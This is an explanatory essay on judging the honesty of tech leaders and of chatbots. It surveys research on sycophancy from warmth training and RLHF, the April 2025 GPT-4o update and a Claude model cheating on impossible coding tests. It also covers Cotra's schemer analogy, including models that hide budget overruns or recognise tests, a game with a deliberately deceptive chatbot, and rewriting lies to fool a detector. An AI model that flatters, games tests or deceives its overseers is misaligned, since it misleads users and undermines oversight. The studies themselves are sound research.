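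Some evidence in Anthropic's favor also doesn't depend on how Amodei comes across. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the company refused to let the military use its models to launch autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. Remnick recounts on WNYC Studios that the defense secretary called Anthropic a national security risk, President Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools, and the company sued. Anthropic accepted a loss, which suggests that it meant those two limits. But the loss was smaller than it looked, because the refusal won the company admirers among its employees and customers. The refusal also doesn't show how Anthropic will treat its other commitments.

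### Sam Bankman-Fried

Concern about AI safety doesn't seem to make people better judges of character. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and funds a large share of AI safety work. His charitable fund gave millions to AI safety projects, and FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

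Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came across as honest in an unusual way. He wore shorts and left his hair uncombed, spoke in probabilities, admitted uncertainty and said he would give his fortune away. A profile published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital described its partners gushing over him in the chat of a video call while he played a computer game. Sequoia later wrote off the more than $200 million it had invested in FTX. In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that the assets of his trading firm, Alameda Research, consisted largely of a token that FTX had created. FTX was bankrupt within ten days, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge then sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

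The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had known Bankman-Fried for about a decade and was advising his charitable fund when FTX collapsed. Others had become suspicious much earlier. A large part of Alameda's staff quit in 2018, and *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and kept poor records. FTX didn't exist yet, so the warnings weren't about stealing from its customers, but they were still a reason to ask for audited accounts. The movement's leaders would have learned more from a balance sheet than from knowing him for another ten years.

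### Whether personal acquaintance helps

People who know a leader do not necessarily judge his honesty better than viewers do. In the laboratory, talking with a speaker made observers more trusting but no more accurate. Those speakers were strangers, but the cases here fit the same pattern. MacAskill had far more contact with Bankman-Fried than any viewer did and was still wrong about him. The colleagues who judged Bankman-Fried better had seen how he kept the books.

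People who know a leader may also have a stake in his success or failure. Employees and investors may lose money if he is ousted, and rivals may gain. Farrow says some people who had raised concerns about Altman changed their position once he was succeeding. Over the 18 months of Farrow's reporting, sources who had been afraid to speak on the record became willing to do so. Altman's behavior toward them dated from years earlier, so their silence didn't mean they had trusted him.

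Insiders do have access to more statements and to what happened afterward. Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's shortcomings for more than a year before the firing. Viewers can't do this slow work, and many colleagues never attempt it. Sutskever and Achiam could both be telling the truth about Altman, because Achiam vouched for his own dealings with Altman, which can't show whether Altman told someone else the opposite.

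## Where a chatbot's tone comes from

A chatbot's manner comes from training, so researchers can train one to be warmer and count whether it makes more false statements, an experiment they can't run on Sam Altman.

### How a model acquires a manner

A chatbot's model first learns to predict the next words in text, most of it written by people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of moods and manners to predict well. After this stage, it can continue a document in the voice of a patient nurse or a pushy salesman. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), later training brings out and refines one such character, the "Assistant". If this is right, part of a chatbot's manner comes from other people's writing, and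 nobody at the company chose it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives an odd example, a message in which Claude promised the company's staff to deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie".

The later training has two main parts, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The signals based on what users like train the model on human approval, and the weight developers give them affects its tone even if nobody is thinking about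 tone.

Developers also shape tone on purpose. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly. Developers can't fully predict the results, and Anthropic calls this work "more of an art than a science" in *Persona vectors*.

Finally, instructions given at the time of use can change a chatbot's tone without retraining, so the same model can be curt in one app and gushing in another. A company can put written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages, and can add a profile of the user or earlier conversations. Users can also write their own instructions.

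### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how changing only the style of the training data affects accuracy. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. The rewritten replies were more empathetic and informal, and validated the user more. The researchers then trained five models on them: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Alibaba's Qwen-32b. Human raters found the trained models warmer than the originals.

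Both versions of each model then answered 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, plus 125 prompts on conspiracy theories and other disinformation from the MASK benchmark. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% across tasks. The warm versions made more errors on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which raised the typical error rate by about 60% but is well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing an interesting response.

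The gap between warm and original models changed when users added something personal to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief ("I think the answer is London") | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The rows for sadness and false beliefs stand out, and a kind listener finds it hardest to disagree with someone who is unhappy and mistaken.

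The extra training does not seem to have broadly damaged the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points.

In the best control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, covers only two of these models, and the cold versions made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in around 90% of conditions. The journal version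 adds GPT-4o, and the share is 79%.

Developers can therefore change a model's tone a great deal with little effect on its accuracy, as the cold versions of GPT-4o and Qwen show. They can also change it in a way that lowers accuracy but not scores on standard tests. In either case, users can't judge the model's accuracy from its tone, and a user who took warmth as a good sign would pick the less accurate of two versions of the same model.

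Adding warmth through a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects, though one model's error rate rose by up to 14 percentage points when the user stated a false belief. All five models date from 2024, and a commercial developer might reward accuracy while adding warmth, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They suspect that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, and that a model learns both together.

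### How approval turns into agreement

The warmth experiment produced sycophancy without rewarding approval, but rewarding approval can produce it more directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer and gives each a score *r*. Training then pushes the chatbot toward high scores while keeping it fairly close to where it started. In the ideal case, each answer *y* ends up with a new probability:

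P_new(*y*) ∝ P_old(*y*) × e^(β*r*)

Here β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and every agreeing answer scores Δ points higher than every correcting one. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). If βΔ is 1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. If βΔ is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. With βΔ at 2, a model that agreed once in 1,000 answers before training would agree less than 1% of the time afterward, so this much training has little effect when the model is already sure of the facts.

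The gap Δ comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In the usual statistical model, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, Δ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 2.5, that mild preference doubles agreement from 20% to about 40%. The effect depends on the average of these log-odds, so a few agreeing answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh a mild preference for the rest.

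To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favored it and rarer on the others. So rewarding approval often pushes a model toward the truth, but it does harm on questions where raters prefer agreement with a wrong answer.

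How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), graded how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points in the three sets. In many of those cases the user was right, so agreeing was the correct response. These results weaken, but don't refute, the popular explanation that models learn to flatter because people rate flattery highly. A small preference can grow under training, and the study did not train a model on the ratings.

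Not all ratings favor agreement. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in ratings that researchers designed to capture diverse values across five countries. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings favor agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because that person shares the mistake. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and the two sets of ratings differ in many other ways.

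Sycophancy can come from written criteria as well as from human ratings. Developers have AI models grade answers against such criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write some for desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on the opposite criteria. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effects went in both directions.

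A one-paragraph profile of the user had a larger effect. Placed just before the question, it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models also agreed more with users who signaled that they weren't open to disagreement. Ronan Farrow gives a similar account of how Altman deals with people.

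### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

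The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, a thumbs-up is a rating by the person who asked the question. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no figures that would let outsiders separate the ratings' effect from that of the other changes.

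The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

In this case the testers' impression of the chatbot's manner was right and the numbers were wrong, which seems to go against most of the evidence on human speakers. But the testers had an advantage over someone watching a chief executive on television, because they had spent a lot of time with earlier versions and could compare. They were also judging the tone itself, which was the fault. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so this one success can't show how reliable their impressions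 are.

### An apology on request

On December 28, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and posted a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request. A few days later, a message on Grok's account began "I deeply regret an incident" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* documents that Newsweek ran a headline that Grok "Apologizes" and Reuters ran one that began "Grok says".

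According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had asked for the message, prompting Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Someone else asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok replied by dismissing the image as "just pixels" and telling anyone offended to log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character. Ars Technica reported in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) that xAI itself had made no statement for days.

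The two messages can't both express Grok's attitude, and neither is evidence of one, because the users had specified the attitude in advance. The messages also committed nobody to a position. A company spokesman can write a contrite or a defiant statement on request too, but if he published both on the same day, he would lose his job and his employer would have to explain which one it meant.

Techdirt's conclusion that a language model can never admit to anything may be right about remorse, but the apology also contained factual claims that a reader can check regardless of who asked for them. The description of the image could be accurate. The claim that xAI was reviewing the matter had no visible support, and more than a week after the image, *Wired* counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes. Reporters who treated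 the apology as a confession did not ask xAI what it had changed, which would have helped.

### Composed text and what lies behind it

A chatbot has no face or voice in a text exchange, so any leakage of the kind cue theories predict in liars would have to appear in its wording. Research on models' internals suggests that the wording can be calm even when something inside the model is not.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its internal activity while it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional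 words. In a message from a user who mentioned taking Tylenol, raising the dose to a dangerous level strengthened the "afraid" pattern and weakened the "calm" pattern.

The patterns also affect behavior. In one test the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. To test whether the pattern caused this kind of cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it, and cheating became more common. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made cheating less common.

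When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and its writing was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by the same amount, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion. A reader looking for agitation would have missed the cheating in those cases.

This evidence comes from one company's research on its own model, and the researchers produced the composed cheating by interfering with the model, so it shows that such cheating can happen but not how often. A "desperate" pattern is also not a lie, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. The comparison with human leakage is loose, too, because a nervous witness stays nervous throughout the interview, whereas these patterns mostly relate to the passage the model is processing or about to write. When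 the model writes a story, for example, they follow the characters. The model may therefore have no lasting state that could leak.

One of Anthropic's examples resembles the case of the chatbot that claimed to have read a contract. A user asked Claude to review "the contract I attached" without attaching one, and the "surprised" pattern spiked during the model's reasoning. So a model can contain information that a file is missing, and developers may be able to read that information even if the model's reply doesn't reveal it.

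Training could make the wording even less informative. Anthropic warns that training models to suppress emotional expression might not remove the underlying patterns and could teach models to mask them. Raters who prefer calm answers could unintentionally push a model toward such masking.

### The child who hires a chief executive

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, uses a story about hiring to explain why good behavior in training proves little. In the version that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, published with an interview, an eight-year-old orphan inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, manage the money and act as a parent. The child can use only an interview or a work trial of the child's own design, without résumés or reference checks. Because the child is so rich, many people apply.

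Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes "sycophants" as wanting the child to be pleased with them in the short run, even at the child's expense. "Schemers" want the money and will behave well until they can take it. All three have reason to do well in the interview, so the child can't tell from it which is which. Cotra thinks people will be in the child's position when they train models that know much more than they do.

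Boards choosing a chief executive have a milder version of this problem. In the hypothetical example of 200 would-be leaders, hiring only people who seemed sincere helped slightly. If Cotra's three kinds of candidate all pass equally often, the interview doesn't change the mix, and it can even make the mix worse. Cotra describes a developer who rewards a model for good code produced on a small computing budget. A model that exceeds the budget and hides it will produce better code, and the developer will reward it.

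Training a model differs from a board choosing a leader in ways that make training look worse and in ways that make it look better. A board picks an adult whose character is already formed, whereas training changes the model with every reward. If a developer catches a model cheating and penalizes it, the cheating may stop because the model has become honest or because it has become more careful, and its behavior afterward may look the same. Cotra calls this one of her biggest worries. Others compare training to raising a child who sometimes gets away with sneaking candy but is caught often enough to grow up thinking it isn't worth it. A model that starts out weak might learn honesty in the same way and keep it. Cotra considers the question open and wants experiments. If Marks and colleagues are right that training brings out a character the model had already learned from text, then training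 is partly selection, and the comparison to a board choosing among candidates fits better.

The story also assumes that candidates have motives before they arrive. The warm models' additional errors can be explained without assuming that the models wanted to please, and the GPT-4o update acted like Cotra's sycophant because of how OpenAI had combined the rewards used to train it. For today's chatbots, "sycophant" may describe only a pattern in the answers.

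The child is also worse off than a real developer, who can interview a model a thousand times without it remembering the earlier interviews, and change one detail each time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of a user's profile this way. A board can't do this with a human candidate, though it can call his former colleagues, as Sam Bankman-Fried's backers could have done. The developer's advantage shrinks if a model can recognize that it is being tested, because then, as Cotra points out, the model could pass whether or not it has the trait the test is meant to detect.

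## Experiments on people judging AI honesty

Researchers can instruct a chatbot to deceive people and then test whether they notice. In *RogueAI* (2026), Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues did this with a detective game at a three-day science festival run in Italy.

### A game with one licensed deceiver

The player reads a short case file and then types up to four questions to each of two chatbots, labeled IA-1 and IA-2. One has instructions always to tell the truth, while the other may lie when that helps it. Both run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and neither has access to the other's conversation. The player ends the game by permanently "shutting off" one of them, and each has instructions to persuade the player to spare it.

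In one story, someone has stolen a university's bank passwords and bought the parts for a small supercomputer. The deceptive chatbot did it during a malfunction that freed it from supervision. The truthful chatbot was shut down for about an hour that evening. It is supposed to be too embarrassed to mention this unless the player asks about that time, which can make an honest suspect seem evasive.

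The game is harder than the riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies, because the deceptive chatbot can also tell the truth. In about 7% of games, players tried the riddle's solution and asked one chatbot what the other would say. Players were right in 57.1% of those games, about the same as in the other games.

Players finished 415 games and picked the deceiver in 235 of them, or 56.6%. The margin of error is about five points, so they probably did better than guessing, but only slightly. Players who asked all eight questions did no better, picking correctly 56.4% of the time. Players were right 46.7% of the time in a story where the deceptive chatbot also impersonated a superhero and 59.9% of the time in one about an offensive email, but chance could explain the differences among the stories.

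In 37% of games, the player accused a chatbot outright, for instance by telling it that it was lying. Those players were right 50.6% of the time, and the rest 60.2%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already settled on a suspect and were giving it a chance to deny the accusation convincingly. But players chose whether to accuse, so those who were getting nowhere may have turned to accusations. If accusing made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time. Asking about details such as timestamps and access logs didn't help either (52.8%, against 59.5% for players who didn't ask), probably because both chatbots knew the facts of the case and players had no records to check the answers against.

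### Signs that players missed

After the festival, the researchers compared 2,269 replies by the two kinds of chatbot.

| Feature of the replies | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Question marks per reply | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Replies with a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Ellipses per reply | 0.004 | 0.024 |

They then fitted a formula to these features in some of the games and tested it on the others. It identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time, 19 percentage points more than the players did. Question marks were the most useful feature, followed by hedges. Ellipses, the closest thing in writing to a pause, were too rare for the difference to be reliable. Choosing the chatbot that wrote less would have been right in 60.8% of games.

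This seems to reverse Hartwig and Bond's lens-model finding that people judging human speakers fail mainly because the cues are weak. In the game, the cues were strong enough for a simple formula to work, but the players made little use of them. Candussio and colleagues think players were testing what the chatbots claimed, while the useful cues were in how the chatbots said it.

It is still odd that players missed the hedging, because people usually treat uncertainty as a sign of lying. The difference may have been too small to see. Over four replies, a deceptive chatbot would hedge in 1.2 on average and a truthful one in 0.7, which is hard to notice without counting. The difference in questions was easier to spot, at about 1.4 against 0.5, but a chatbot that ends its reply with a question can seem helpful.

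The reversal is also smaller than the raw scores suggest, because the players had an easier task than observers in most lie-detection experiments. They compared two suspects and knew that exactly one was deceptive. If the two kinds of chatbot differ by *d* standard deviations on the formula's scale, the formula will pick the deceiver out of a pair Φ(*d*/√2) of the time but judge a single chatbot correctly only Φ(*d*/2) of the time. A score of 75.6% on pairs implies that *d* is about 0.98, which means about 69% for chatbots judged one at a time. Formulas that combine many cues reach about 68% with human liars. The same conversion reduces the players' 56.6% to about 55%, compared with 54% for people judging people.

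So both formulas and people detected these chatbots about as well as they detect human liars. The signs were unusually crude, since a few lines of code can count question marks, while many cues in studies of human speakers require a person to judge the content of a statement.

### Why the signs may belong to the game

The researchers' instructions may have produced much of the difference. In all three stories, they told the deceptive chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked about the crucial moment. A chatbot that follows this instruction will tend to ask questions back and say less. They told the truthful chatbot to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. The formula may therefore have detected the instruction to dodge questions, and a chatbot told to deny everything flatly might show other signs, or none.

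The game had other limits. It used one model, now old, and the conversations were in Italian. The players were festival visitors at a shared computer, with unknown experience of chatbots, and the crimes were fictional. Every player also knew that one suspect was deceptive, which in Levine's theory is enough to stop people from believing by default. A person asking a chatbot about a contract gets no such warning and has no truthful version of the chatbot for comparison. And a chatbot that wrongly claims to have read the contract may not be concealing anything, in which case its answers need not be evasive.

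Giving players the formula's verdict might not close the gap either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged honesty with help from a lie-detection model. The model alone would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth 90% of the time, but people who saw its judgments would do so only 76% of the time. They did worse because they wrongly rejected its confident accusations, which fits Bond and DePaulo's view that people are reluctant to call anyone a liar.

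### An adviser who is always wrong

Most people who use a chatbot want advice and have no particular reason to be suspicious. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether such people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded which participants switched to its answer.

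When participants never learned the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference. On the questions participants had felt least sure about, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 90% of them, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%. In a later experiment, the adviser argued for a false answer to the question that each participant had been most confidently right about. Without feedback, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 38%, and the one with the terrible record persuaded 48%, a gap that chance could explain.

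This changed when participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The good adviser then persuaded 67% of them and the bad one 21%. Their trust in the adviser started high and fell as they saw errors.

The conversations themselves did help people tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of that later experiment, which also concerned questions participants felt sure about, those without feedback accepted true answers much more often than false ones (81% against 48%). There was no such difference when participants got only a hint that named an answer without giving reasons. So a person who knows a subject can often see that an argument is bad. But participants who rejected a false argument didn't trust the adviser less afterward.

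Participants also couldn't tell a mistaken adviser from a dishonest one. Those who got feedback knew that the bad adviser was usually wrong, but they found error and dishonesty about equally likely as explanations. On average, they gave a rating of 5.7 out of 7 for the likelihood that the adviser had made errors and 5.9 for the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. It had in fact been instructed to do so.

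A final experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with both arguing for assigned answers by text under the same instructions. Participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with humans. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it correctly guessed that it was an AI, so they were not simply mistaking it for a well-informed person.

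In the last conversation, human advisers arguing for a false answer that they had themselves believed succeeded 43% of the time. Those who had originally chosen the right answer, and so were arguing against their own view, succeeded only 26% of the time. This could be a rare case of insincerity weakening an argument, but questions that the advisers found easy may also have been easier for the people they advised.

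The experiments overstate the risk from an ordinary assistant in one respect, because the researchers told the models to persuade and allowed them to make things up. Most participants were psychology students, and the questions were ones people commonly get wrong. Still, the results without feedback are closest to everyday use, because people ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

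*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. About 21% of the people who saw this disclosure didn't recall it afterward, while 2% of those who saw a plain label identifying the chatbot as AI forgot the label. Few people needed the label, since 98% of a group without one also recognized that they had been talking to a chatbot.

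### Warmth and personal touches

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Two experiments from May 2026 tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people rely on it more.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same content rewritten with an "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

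Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers had a detectable effect on whether people checked them. Checking was mostly a habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less often.

Warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers (*p* = .030). In the researchers' statistical model, it roughly doubled the odds, raising agreement from about 35% to about 53% for an otherwise average participant. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds. Warmth had no statistically significant effect on how many of these questions people got right.

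The simplest reading of the finding is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The estimated effect on agreement with *right* answers was nearly as large as the effect for wrong answers and just missed significance (*p* = .057), so the finding doesn't show that warmth specifically makes people accept errors. A human speaker with an honest demeanor has the same advantage, which is harmful only when the speaker is wrong.

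The same three researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which had 407 participants. They invented a city that was planning a flood barrier and showed people an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks. People decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same points with everyone. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and it either related the points to the participant's job, studies or hobbies or didn't mention them.

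The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth, or only the personal references, reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100. With both added, the effect was about the same as with neither. Across the versions, 38–44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Of those who had first approved it, 54–60% rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. The versions did not differ detectably on this measure.

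This scenario had no established correct answer, so the switching doesn't show that people made worse decisions. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so it's hard to say how much of the switching came from the conversation. But the lopsidedness of the switching suggests that the arguments caused most of it, and they were effective in a flat tone.

Warmth helped in the quiz but hurt in the budget debate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may make an adviser look less competent on a serious matter, and that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they haven't tested either idea. In both experiments, people also rated the neutral chatbot above the middle of the warmth scale, so the comparison was between a friendly chatbot and a very friendly one. Neither study supports a general rule that warmth makes people gullible.

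### Confident wording, hedges and long answers

People seem to penalize a chatbot for admitting doubt. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an AI search engine less and agreed with its answers less often when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

Hedges such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence, according to research summarized in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), so they may not show when a chatbot is likely to be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes models as favoring decisiveness over hedging. In one of these studies, from 2023, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, whether the explanations were good or bad. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe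 or the user sounded anxious, so a frightened person asking about a serious illness might be less likely to hear the odds than someone asking out of curiosity.

This makes the lesson of RogueAI hard to apply. In that game, hedging was a sign of the deceiver, but a user who concluded that hedging chatbots are lying would distrust the ones that admit real doubt and prefer the ones that report 94% confidence in everything.

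Long explanations raise a similar problem, because they can help people when the answer is right but mislead them when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but people did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

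In Jones and colleagues' experiment with hints, a full conversation persuaded 42% of people, while a hint alone persuaded 17%. The difference could come from the reasons, the length or the back-and-forth. Length alone seems unlikely to explain it, since longer conversations didn't persuade more people. The personal references in the flood-barrier experiment also added about 21 words to each answer without making the assistant more convincing.

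RogueAI could read its chatbots' answers aloud, which might also have affected players' judgments, but Candussio and colleagues didn't compare games with and without sound. Each label had its own fixed synthetic voice, whichever role the chatbot was playing, so players couldn't use the choice of voice to identify the deceptive chatbot. People judge human speakers' honesty about as accurately from a transcript as from video with sound. Listeners have even less reason to expect an advantage from a synthetic voice, because the software makes it sound calm.

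### Making lies look true

The deceptive chatbot in RogueAI improvised. A model that can revise its text and learn how it comes across may leave fewer signs of deception. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave this revision task to people and to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

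The researchers started with short personal stories, some true and some invented, and a program they had trained to tell the two apart, which was right 78% of the time. The rewriters had to make a true story look false or a false one look true without changing its meaning. After each attempt they saw the program's classification and its confidence, and they could try up to ten times. The researchers used only stories the program had classified correctly and with high confidence, and analyzed 501 sets of attempts.

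| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

To make a story look false, people cut the sensory detail that true accounts tend to have and added words about thinking. They did the opposite to make a story look true. This supports Hartwig and Bond's view that people have a fairly good sense of what lies look like, even though they describe it badly when asked. Llama made the same changes for both tasks, adding signs of truth each time.

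To test whether any rewriting by a language model makes text look true, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the stories but did not mention deception. One paraphrase made 35.4% of the false stories pass as true, compared with 53.8% for a first attempt by a model asked to deceive the program. So both the rewriting itself and the attempt to deceive contributed. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a false statement may unintentionally make it more likely to pass a lie detector.

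The experiment targeted only one program, and nobody has shown that the rewritten stories would fool people. The program may have relied on features of the text that human readers ignore. The researchers also started with its most confident verdicts, some of which would have weakened after almost any change. They tested only Llama in the full experiment, after it beat two other open-weight models. A newer model, or one given examples of convincing lies, might succeed where Llama failed. People also had trouble keeping the meaning of the stories, and the researchers dropped 70 of their attempts for that reason.

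### Wrong answers that win approval

The researchers told Llama to make a story look true, but not how to do it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an earlier and much-cited paper, tested whether training can make a model more misleading when nobody intends it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on signals meant to stand in for human approval and compared their answers before and after.

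In one task, the model answered a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its answer. Evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which is roughly how the students had been checking them.

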